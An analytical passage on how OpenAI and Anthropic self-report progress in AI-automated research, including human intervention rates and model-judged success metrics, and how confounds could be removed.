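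AI companies have far more experience with automated research than any outside group, but they choose what to publish. All of the following claims are self-reported.

In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the final stages of training Luna, a smaller model, and had saved the company's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that the 81-page document OpenAI published about the models' capabilities and safety doesn't mention this. In *Research acceleration*, published in September, OpenAI reported that people still set its research priorities and had intervened in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that its agents completed successfully.

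The meaning of that last figure depends on what kind of help the agents received. Restarting a crashed job takes far less judgment than telling an agent to drop a hypothesis. If most interventions were of the second kind, the agents would have the same weakness as those in the shadow evaluations, and their supervisors would be correcting it several times a day.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended sessions with Claude Code, its programming agent, as evidence of progress towards self-improvement. According to Kirgis and colleagues, a language model judged whether those sessions succeeded. In September, Anthropic added a measure of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made those ratings too, and people still supervised the work.

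Both of Anthropic's trends compare successive models, so better training, longer reasoning and better agent programs could all have contributed. The tasks probably changed too. As staff learn what a model does well, they give it more of that work, and its success rate can rise without any improvement in the model. The success rate could also fall despite an improvement if staff give a better model harder problems.

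The companies could remove most of these confounds with little extra work. They already record which tasks needed human help, so they could rerun a sample of those tasks with the same model at low and max effort, and count how often someone had to correct the agent's choice of experiment or its interpretation of a result.
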